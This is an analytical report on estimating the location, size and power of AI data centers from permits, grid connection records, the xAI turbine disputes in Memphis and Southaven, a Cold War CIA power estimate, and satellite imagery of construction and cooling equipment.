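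In both cases the reviewers had to know which organisms the scientists would study in order to calculate the risk of an escape. Each siting dispute therefore put part of the research program on the public record. Data center reviews don't disclose what the chips compute, because noise and exhaust are the same for any workload.

### Documents that data center developers file

The first document is usually about zoning, the local rules on what a landowner may build and where. A rezoning application shows the site's boundaries and the planned number and height of the buildings, sometimes years before anyone has chosen the chips. Where the zoning already allows data centers, the developer may not need a public vote. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, ended this automatic permission in March 2025, so new projects need elected supervisors to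 approve them after a hearing.

Building permits come later and contain more detail, such as floor plans, floor area and the name of the contractor. Officials check them against fire and structural codes. The floor plans can show how many server halls a developer intends to build, but the developer can fill the halls with whatever equipment it likes.

Air permits tend to reveal the most about power. Nearly every data center needs one because its diesel backup generators pollute, and a site that burns gas for its main supply needs one too. Epoch AI reports that the permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often also includes blueprints, the address, the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings. Regulators use the generator data to calculate emissions. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that could emit more than a certain tonnage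 of a pollutant each year faces a much stricter review, so many operators accept a legal limit on running hours to stay below the threshold.

Permits can also show the size of the cooling system. Epoch AI found a permit document for one building at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, that lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling tower removes about 4.4 kilowatts of heat per ton. The building's towers can therefore remove about 212 MW of heat. There is no comparable figure for a site that cools its chips with outside air instead of evaporating water.

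Local governments often reduce a developer's taxes in return for investment, and the agreement is usually a public document. It may describe the land, the buildings, the promised spending and the construction deadlines. Epoch AI used one such agreement to study the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center in Texas.

Construction permits describe a developer's plans. Epoch AI considers them one of the most reliable sources on a site's future but warns that schedules slip and projects grow or shrink. A permit for ten buildings is good evidence that the developer wants to be able to build ten, but it provides little evidence of when the last one will contain working chips.

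### Estimating power from generators

An analyst can estimate a site's power from its air permit. Suppose the permit covers 100 diesel generators of 3 MW each, of which 10 are spares. The other 90 can supply 270 MW. If the operator bought enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, the total facility power is 270 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives an IT power of about 193 to 225 MW. At 10 MW per 10,000 H100s, the site could run roughly 193,000 to 225,000 of them.

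The weakest step is the assumption that the generators cover the whole site. Epoch AI finds that operators often buy that much backup, but that some buy far less, which is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. If the generators in the example covered only half the load, the site would be twice as large as the estimate. One plausible reason for buying less is that developers save a training run's progress at intervals, so a power cut loses them hours of work, while a company that serves customers has to keep running. If that is the reason, the method would underestimate the size of the sites where the most training happens.

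Smaller errors make estimates of a facility's power capacity too high. An analyst may not know how many generators are spares, and some permits list an engine's mechanical power, which is several percent higher than its electrical output. Because of these problems, Epoch AI checks generator totals against other evidence, such as estimates from cooling equipment.

The same permit may cover both diesel engines for emergencies and gas turbines that run all day as the main supply. Adding them together would count the same load twice, so they need separate totals.

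### The gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented dispute over an AI data center's permits concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024, before the local utility had finished the substation that would supply most of its power, so the company installed gas turbines on the site. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that opposed the turbines, the approval process was held in private and surprised even some local leaders.

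*Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (August 2024) counted nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. It was sent to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis. xAI had apparently not applied for an air permit for any of the turbines. The letter argued that at least the four largest, at 16 MW each, needed a permit before installation, even if they were temporary.

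In March 2025, opponents photographed the site from a small plane and counted 35 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center pointed out in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* that xAI had applied for fewer. Local officials said only 15 were running. According to the NAACP, a civil rights organization that joined the dispute, thermal images from April showed nearly all 35 giving off heat.

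Accounts conflict on what xAI was allowed to run at that point. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, writes that the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines and clearly violated them. Local sources say that xAI had no air permit and that the 15 were permanent turbines it had applied to install. The Memphis Flyer reported that the county answered complaints about the 35 turbines by saying that the temporary ones were not pertinent to that application. According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, county officials held that temporary turbines needed no permit. The local version fits the later proceedings better, since the county defended its exemption and did not accuse xAI of exceeding a limit.

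In July 2025 the county approved the 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local group appealed, and in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal. According to the Memphis Flyer, the health department's lawyers told the board that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised them that the temporary turbines did not need a permit. On January 15, 2026, the EPA said that such turbines do need permits before they run.

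By then xAI had removed most of the Memphis turbines. A satellite image from October 19, 2025, shows 12, which the Federation of American Scientists takes as a sign that the company was keeping to its limit of 15. xAI's property affiliate has asked the county to lower the permitted number to 12, according to a *Public Notice* from the Shelby County Health Department. Outsiders could easily count the turbines because they stand outdoors, but could not tell from a photograph whether 35 were legal, since that depended on how officials read an exemption.

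xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2, its second and larger Memphis data center, just across the Mississippi border in Southaven. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch AI suggested the company may have wanted faster approval. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it did not need an air permit because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

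xAI began with 18 turbines that August, and by July 2026 it had 69. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that the company gave the state no prior notice as it added them. When the number reached 46, the regulator said that xAI did not have to notify it. Anyone who had relied on air permits to follow the growth of Colossus 2 would have missed every one of these machines.

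The Southaven plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW by July 2026, according to Scientific American. That figure would overstate the size of Colossus 2. Even the largest site Epoch AI knew of in late 2026 would need only about 1,450 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4, and Colossus 2 is smaller. The plant also supplies at least one other data center, and a company that makes its own electricity needs spare turbines and may install capacity for future buildings.

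A state board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines after a public hearing in February 2026, as Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. They will form a 1.2-gigawatt plant that replaces the temporary turbines. Under an order of July 30, xAI agreed to start retiring the temporary turbines on August 18 and to remove the last by July 14, 2027. The state let 13 of them run past the original 12 months because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant.

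The NAACP had meanwhile filed a federal lawsuit in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to sue polluters. The case concerned 27 turbines that the NAACP said xAI had installed between August and December 2025. The turbines could generate at least 495 MW and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also requested an emergency order to stop the pollution, as Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing it, announced in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

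The federal government sided with xAI. In June, the Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer asked for the case to be dismissed, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On October 19 the court refused a Justice Department attempt to end the case. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

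On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the company's gas turbines in Mississippi. She accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt but held that the state's view did not bind the court. The plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The judge also rejected the argument that private suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The ruling allowed the case to continue and did not decide penalties.

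xAI thus ran its turbines in Southaven for more than a year before a judge rejected the exemption, and the data center was working all that time. An AI rule that depended on similar definitions, such as what counts as temporary or as a single site, could face the same delay, and a training run takes only months.

### Shell companies and confidentiality agreements

Permits often carry an unfamiliar company name. xAI's Memphis permit belongs to CTC Property LLC, and its Southaven turbines belong to MZX Tech. In February 2025, the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (2025) issued a data center permit to CLOP Ashland VA LLC, at an address in Minnesota. *Permit R13-3715* (2025), from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection, covers an off-grid power plant for a planned data center campus, and its holder is an energy company with a New York mailing address. Air regulators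 accept a subsidiary because they need only a legal entity they can fine.

Developers have ordinary business reasons for using such companies, including the fear that landowners will raise prices. But the secrecy can last through the public decision. In 2018 the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center by a developer called Sharka LLC. Officials declined to say who was behind the project, and the city confirmed that it was Google only after the approval, as Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in 2019.

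Many local officials also sign confidentiality agreements before a company will discuss its plans. In a 2025 article for the Virginia Mercury, Bonds and Newby found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined with existing or proposed data centers. Some secrecy continues after construction. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers there used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city dropped the suit the next year, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

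The original version of Florida's SB 484, introduced for the 2026 session, barred government agencies from signing confidentiality agreements about proposed data centers, and Wisconsin legislators introduced a similar ban that year. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required data centers to report their water use. The European Union requires data center operators to report on each site to a central database, but the authorities publish only totals and keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

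A confidentiality agreement keeps residents and researchers from learning about a project, but the officials who sign it know about the project, and a national regulator with the legal power to demand the project's documents could obtain them. Missing records hinder outside researchers more often. Epoch AI notes that some local governments publish no permits online and that rules vary widely within the United States and even more between countries. Without permits, it is hard to predict a site's growth, especially before construction starts.

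### The absence of questions about computing

None of the permits in this section requires the developer to report what the data center will compute, so a developer could answer every question truthfully without mentioning AI. Zoning officials decide whether the building suits its surroundings, building inspectors check that it is safe to occupy, and air regulators check that its exhaust stays within limits.

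One American permitting rule, Executive Order 14318, does mention AI training. President Trump issued it in July 2025 to speed up federal permits, and it defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI inference, training, simulation or the production of synthetic data. Developers benefit from showing that their projects fit this definition, so they have a reason to declare AI sites instead of hiding them. But the definition covers both training and inference, and developers don't have to say which they plan to do, how large their models will be or who will use the chips.

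A new tenant doesn't need a new permit either. SpaceX has agreed to offer data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026). If another developer trained a model on chips in Memphis, the air permits would still name xAI's subsidiaries.

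## Grid connection requests and utility records

Before a large data center can draw power from the grid, its developer has to tell the local utility where the site will be, how many megawatts it will need and by when. Developers often do this before they apply for building or air permits, because the land is of little use without power. Utilities therefore hold some of the earliest information about the size of planned AI data centers, but they publish very little of it.

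### From the first inquiry to full load

Connection procedures differ between American utilities. Those in Texas are among the best documented because the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has explained them in public filings. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW.

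The process starts when the developer or a land broker asks the utility whether it could supply a certain load at a certain place. The utility notes the location, the megawatts and the hoped-for date, sometimes under a project code name. Normally nobody outside the utility sees this record.

To request a connection, the developer files a formal application and pays a deposit or study fee, which in Texas is at least $100,000 for a large load. The application names a company, gives the expected demand and includes evidence that the developer controls the land, such as a deed, a lease or an option to buy. The utility keeps the application and sends the details of large loads to the grid operator, ERCOT, but the public sees only totals. Grid operators publish much more about power plants waiting for a connection, listing each plant's location, capacity and fuel.

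Engineers then carry out a study, simulating the grid with the new load attached to find which lines and transformers would overload. In Texas the developer must also supply a dynamic model, which describes how the site's equipment will behave when the grid is disturbed. By August 2026, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18 percent acceptable on first review.

Study files may soon show how much of a site's power goes to computing and how much to cooling, which outsiders can only estimate from a typical PUE (the ratio of total power to IT power). *Trendline on Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive, describes a May 2026 alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. The alert told planners to collect the expected minimum and maximum demand of large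 computing sites and the share that goes to IT equipment. Utilities and grid operators generally keep such files confidential for commercial reasons and to protect the grid from attack.

If the grid can take the load, the utility and the developer sign an agreement on the maximum demand, the schedule for reaching it and the payments. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, will require customers above 25 MW to sign 14-year contracts from January 2027. These customers will pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution demand, even if they use less.

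Many of these contracts are private or published with the important numbers blacked out. Some become public because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has to approve agreements about paying for grid upgrades. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) mentions one between the utility PECO and Amazon Data Services for a planned data center in Pennsylvania, which FERC approved in November 2025. A filing like this can link a well-known company to a project that might otherwise appear under a subsidiary's name.

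The utility then builds or extends a substation and the lines that feed it. In Virginia, new lines of 138 kilovolts or more need approval from the State Corporation Commission, and the utility must justify them in a public application. Even without such an application, outsiders can usually see the new substation in satellite images.

Energization is the step at which the utility switches on the connection. In Texas, ERCOT has to approve it for each large load. In August 2026, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines had passed every step except this one. They would take about five years to reach their combined peak demand of 6,608 MW.

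During this load ramp, the utility's meter records how much electricity the site draws from the grid. The readings are better evidence of the site's actual power use than any earlier document, and very frequent readings might help distinguish training from other work. Utilities treat them as confidential customer data, so a regulator would need legal access. It would also need to add any power generated on site.

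### Why queues overstate construction

In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking requests to connect about 474 GW of large loads, about 90 percent of which were data centers. The total was more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. By comparison, Utility Dive cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that all data centers in the United States will need 66 GW in 2027.

ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026 allows a comparison of requested and built load at one date.

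| Stage in the Texas queue, April 2026 | Load |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Requirements before energization met | 22 GW |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 GW |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 GW |

Working sites thus accounted for about 1.3 percent of the total. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the figure for load in operation is the sum of each project's highest recorded demand. A site that is still installing chips therefore counts for less than it will eventually use. Many of the other projects aren't due to open for years, so the 1.3 percent doesn't measure how many will fail.

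Many grid connection requests will not lead to a data center, because a request costs little compared with building one. A developer who wants one campus may request power in several places and build wherever the connection comes first, so one future data center may appear in the records three or four times. Other requests are speculative. A landowner with no tenant and no money for construction may file one because a place in the queue makes the site worth more to a buyer. Developers may also request more power than they need at first, to leave room for expansion.

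A utility sees only the requests in its own territory, so it can't easily detect duplicates, but it can make them more expensive. In July 2025, American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 to study a large load, and the company says this cut its forecast of large loads from 30 GW to 13 GW. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the forecast is still inflated. Ohio regulators had also just required large new data centers to pay for most of the capacity they request, which probably deterred more speculators than the fee did.

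Paperwork requirements also shrink the queue. In 2026 ERCOT began Batch Zero, a combined study of many large requests, to replace the slower practice of studying them one at a time. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, breaks down the roughly 498 GW of requests as of late July. Projects totaling 274 GW had no qualifying study, and others totaling 20 GW had not supplied a dynamic model by the deadline. That left about 205 GW eligible, though ERCOT had not yet checked the developers' evidence.

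Even a signed contract doesn't guarantee that a data center will be running on the planned date. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cites 41 GW of contracted load but also reports American Electric Power's caution that the timing depends on available resources. An AI regulator could use the connection queue as a list of places to watch, but it would have to estimate capacity from contracts, equipment orders and meter readings.

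### Power that bypasses the utility

The same queue can also miss data centers that are already running. A developer who generates power behind the meter can open before the utility has finished its study, as xAI did in Memphis, so the record of a grid connection comes late. Epoch AI finds that sites that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, so most should end up in a utility's files.

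The records may still understate a site's power demand. Suppose a campus needs 1,000 MW, generates 700 MW with its own turbines and requests 300 MW from the utility. The utility would record a 300 MW connection, and an analyst who took this for the site's total demand would miss 70% of it. If the campus never connects to the grid, the utility may have no record.

Federal statistics have a similar gap because the Energy Information Administration's annual inventory of power plants of 1 MW or more includes only plants at sites connected to the grid. An air permit may document the turbines at an off-grid site, if regulators required one.

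Gas deliveries are another possible substitute. A simple gas turbine uses roughly 10,000 British thermal units of fuel for each kilowatt-hour, so generating 100 MW continuously takes about 24 million cubic feet of gas a day. Interstate pipeline companies must post the volumes scheduled at their delivery points, and an analyst could convert these into average power for a site with its own delivery point. This wouldn't work where a local gas company supplies the site along with other customers.

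### The substations in Memphis

The utility records for Colossus 1 are unusually open. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city-owned utility, published a satellite image on which it had marked two substations. The existing substation, northeast of the building, had a capacity of 8 MW. The utility labeled the other, to the northwest, "future" and gave its capacity as 150 MW.

In May 2025, the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW coming through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one. It also said that xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which should arrive in the fall, and that another substation was under construction. The Federation of American Scientists found a third substation in an October 2025 image. It was about the same size as the 142 MW one, and the federation inferred that it could supply roughly 150 MW.

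The inference matches the utility's announcement, but the match is a weak test of the method because the announcement came five months before the image. Substations of equal area can hold transformers of different ratings, and utilities often install spare capacity. Without the utility's figures for the first two substations, the federation would have had nothing at the site to compare the third one with.

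The three connections total 300 MW, which is plausible for the site's reported 200,000 chips. If all the chips were H100s, they would need about 200 MW of IT power by the usual rule of thumb, and the whole facility would draw 280 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. But the real mix includes newer chips that use more power, and xAI also had gas turbines on the site, so the close match may be partly luck.

The records were much less useful in the summer of 2024, when the only substation in service on the utility's map had a capacity of 8 MW and opponents had counted turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. An observer relying on the grid connection alone would have underestimated the site's available power by a factor of more than ten, just as xAI was starting to use it.

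### Rules that affect what regulators and the public can see

Texas has gone furthest in collecting information about planned data centers. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, covers loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must disclose any similar request in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw the one they are filing. They must also describe their backup generators, show that they control the site and provide financial security. The disclosure rule addresses duplicate requests only within the state, so a developer who has filed the same project in Texas and Ohio doesn't have to mention the Ohio request.

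The law also requires a review when a large load sets up next to an existing power plant, because the plant might then have less power for everyone else in an emergency. Vegas notes that the requirement applies only to plants that existed before September 1, 2025. A data center that builds its own new power plant avoids the review.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the grid connection process. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that developers must disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) notes that the governor did not specify how much of its corporate structure a developer must reveal. Regulators must refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply.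 ERCOT has stopped approving large data centers for energization until it finishes checking their eligibility.

Before the audit, developers could meet many of the requirements with a signed declaration. ERCOT can now ask for supporting documents, including equipment purchase orders, construction contracts and company ownership charts. It can also inspect sites due to connect before April 2027. If the developer won't use the electricity itself, ERCOT may ask for its binding contract with the customer who will.

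This last document could help an AI regulator identify who will use a site when the permits name only a shell company. But the customer in the contract may be a cloud company that rents the chips to an AI developer, and ERCOT doesn't ask about such rentals. ERCOT plans to file its reports on December 10, 2026. The public will learn less from them than the state will, because only a confidential version of the report on community effects will name the projects that did not respond.

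Energy Secretary Chris Wright sought the federal proceeding for a different purpose, to speed up connections. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) recounts that he asked FERC on October 23, 2025, to consider rules for connecting large loads to the interstate grid. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or change them. It proposed to define a large load as a commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection at 69 kilovolts or more. Sites that share a location with a power plant fall under separate rules.

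FERC asked the grid operators to be more open about the cost of grid upgrades. For PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, it raised the possibility of a searchable public database of these costs. Published costs could help outsiders find large projects before construction, since an expensive upgrade for one customer suggests a large site. State regulators may also receive more information about which loads cause the upgrades, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*.

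The new rules are still unsettled. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed their reform proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The June orders don't cover the Texas grid (Linklaters, *FERC orders data center integration reforms*). They also don't cover utilities outside the regional grids, and those utilities serve about a third of Americans.

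Federal energy surveys could in principle cover every region. The Energy Information Administration regularly reports electricity sales by broad customer sector, but most data centers are counted in the commercial total and not shown separately. In early 2024, the agency began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, who run similar buildings. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. In 2026, it began pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia to test what a larger survey could collect.

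A survey might be of little use for enforcement. When a federal statistical agency promises to use answers only for statistics, as the U.S. Energy Information Administration does in its survey of commercial buildings, the law bars other agencies from using them against the respondent. An AI regulator would probably need its own power to demand the data.

The European Union's compulsory reporting has a much lower threshold than the American rules. Every data center with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW, enough for about 500 H100s, must report its energy use each year, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. A first assessment for the European Commission, published in 2025, estimated that only about a third of the data centers covered had reported. The reports describe the previous year, so even with full compliance, the authorities would learn about a new site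 only after it had started running, and possibly after a training run had finished.

### Estimating power from a Soviet photograph

American intelligence analysts had a similar problem with Soviet atomic plants during the Cold War. Before 1960, the main way to enrich uranium was gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous amounts of electricity. Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a formerly secret CIA article, that a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to the power it consumed. Several of the plants were in the Urals, and the Soviet Union treated the region's power supply as a secret.

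In August 1958, Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the Boston area's power supply, found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. A diagram on the wall showed power stations and transmission lines, but the censor had covered the names and meters, and only part of the diagram was in the picture.

Reeves first looked for a station he could recognize. One long panel matched a hydroelectric plant whose unusual line connections he knew from a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications described two lines from that plant to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, which let him identify the next panel. He worked across the diagram this way, and checked the number of generators on some panels against the notes of a British delegation that had visited the stations.

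Reeves filled the gaps with other sources. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of one line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance on a map and found that the line would end at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium plant. Photographs from spy balloons showed where lines ran through the forest. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs, along with other material.

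In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the uranium plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent. He put the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, give or take 30 percent. That July, a U-2 spy plane photographed the uranium plant, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his figure was about 10 percent too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so they couldn't use the flight to check the second estimate.

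Reeves had good reason to trust his estimate because he could check it against many independent records and already knew roughly where the atomic sites were. His method depended more on years of collected information than on the photograph. An analyst of data centers has better images and more published documents, but would still need to cross-check power lines, substations and generators against one another.

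Reeves could not determine an unknown site's purpose from its power use. He calculated that a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but analysts learned only after the U-2 flight that it made and stored nuclear weapons. At Verkh Neyvinsk, he could estimate output from power use because he knew that the plant enriched uranium. An analyst who knows only that a building is a data center can't work out what it produces in the same way.

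## Satellite and aerial imagery

Overhead images, unlike permits and grid records, don't depend on a developer filing something or an official releasing it. They also show what a developer has built rather than what it planned. Anyone can download free satellite images or buy sharper ones from companies such as Airbus and Vantor, and some analysts also use planes and drones. Analysts use the images to follow construction, estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and, more recently, look for heat that shows whether the equipment is running.

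### Recognizing a data center from above

The main hall of a large data center is usually a wide building with a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses look the same, so analysts study the equipment outside. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

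Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, such as the 24 on each chiller at Stargate Abilene. Backup generators are long, narrow boxes in rows beside the hall, with no visible fans, which helps distinguish them from chillers. Gas turbines for the main power supply are larger and have round exhaust stacks, so opponents could count xAI's turbines in Memphis from the air.

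An American substation is usually an open gray lot with transformers and thin metal frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates, operators often put the substation inside a building, so an analyst who has studied only American sites could overlook it. An analyst could also wrongly assume that a substation next to a data center serves only that site.

An image's resolution, the length of ground that one pixel covers, limits what an analyst can see. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters. A roof 200 meters long and 100 meters wide covers about 200 pixels in such an image, enough to show that a building is there. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimeters sufficient for identifying substations, generators and most other equipment. Epoch AI uses images of 30 centimeters or finer to count the fans on each cooling unit. A cooling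 tower fan 5.5 meters across spans about 18 pixels at 30 centimeters, but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

A data center is much easier to recognize when the analyst knows roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found a large area of freshly cleared land there in satellite images. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists warns that without such a lead, even a very large data center may look too ordinary to identify. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, visual images also probably cannot distinguish data centers with AI chips from those without them.

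### Dating a project by its construction stages

Overhead images are best at showing change. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can follow: developers clear the site, lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install the cooling equipment and substations. In the last stage, commissioning, engineers test the equipment and bring it into service. This stage leaves few outward signs, so analysts usually have to infer the opening date.

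Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images to estimate when two data center buildings at a site in Nebraska opened. Workers began clearing the land in November 2021. Epoch AI judges that the first building opened on about April 8, 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. It dates the second building's opening to November 19, 2024, when the cooling towers looked newly completed. Epoch AI did not say it was confident that the second building was running until April 2025, after another image showed no obvious construction.

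The third building looked almost finished in May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it opened on June 30. The forecast opening dates for the fourth and fifth buildings, January and July 2028, are much less certain because the images show only cleared land. Epoch AI assumes that the fourth will take a year and eight months from foundation to opening, as the third did, and that the fifth will open about six months later.

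An image taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may also show how the developer has divided the floor and where the rows of racks will stand. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst could use this to estimate the number of racks. This requires a sharp satellite image from the right few weeks, because the finished roof hides the interior.

In its 2026 study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the federation compared the developer's announcements with satellite images. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground there. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so this announcement was accurate.

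On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large parts of the eastern end still bare. The 18-day gap leaves a little doubt about whether the report was premature, but later images remove most of it. Workers were still covering the foundation layer in late May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion on August 22. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

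Khazna also changed the site's opening date. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an informed reader could have doubted that date without any images. By April 2025, Khazna expected to complete the first phase in December 2026, which fits the visible progress much better.

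Investors pay for the same kind of analysis. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe how their firm, SemiAnalysis, predicted a delay at a data center in Denton, Texas. The developer, Core Scientific, had told investors it would deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, spread across several sites including Denton. An image from October 29 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. Chillers are among the last large items to arrive, but AI chips can't run without cooling, so the missing chillers were strong evidence, two months before the deadline, that Core Scientific would miss it.

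Drawing conclusions about the whole industry is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, a company that sells satellite-based analysis, found signs of possible delay at 40 percent of AI data center construction sites. One site was a planned ten-building campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. Oracle and OpenAI both said their projects were on schedule.

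Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute another widely repeated claim, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. The claim came from an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due that year was under construction. SemiAnalysis, which uses software trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, counts more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. It argues that Sightline tracks mostly large, publicly announced projects, many of them speculative. SemiAnalysis isn't neutral, because it sells a competing forecast, but its objection is reasonable. The share of projects delayed depends on which projects the analyst counts, and satellite images don't show which ones to include.

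### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Because the electricity that computers use turns into heat, the capacity of a site's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power they can draw. Epoch AI makes the estimate with two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because the cooling equipment must remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers. The second formula adds the power that the cooling equipment and the rest of the facility use. Suppose a building has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, or 120 MW together. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, its IT power would be 100 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 140 MW.

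An analyst can count the cooling units in an image but can't see their capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how these features relate to capacity. It models chillers and cooling towers separately because a tower that evaporates water removes much more heat for its size.

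The Google building in Omaha allows a check of the first step. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit figure discussed earlier, 144,480 gallons of water per minute, corresponds to about 212 MW, less than 1 percent higher.

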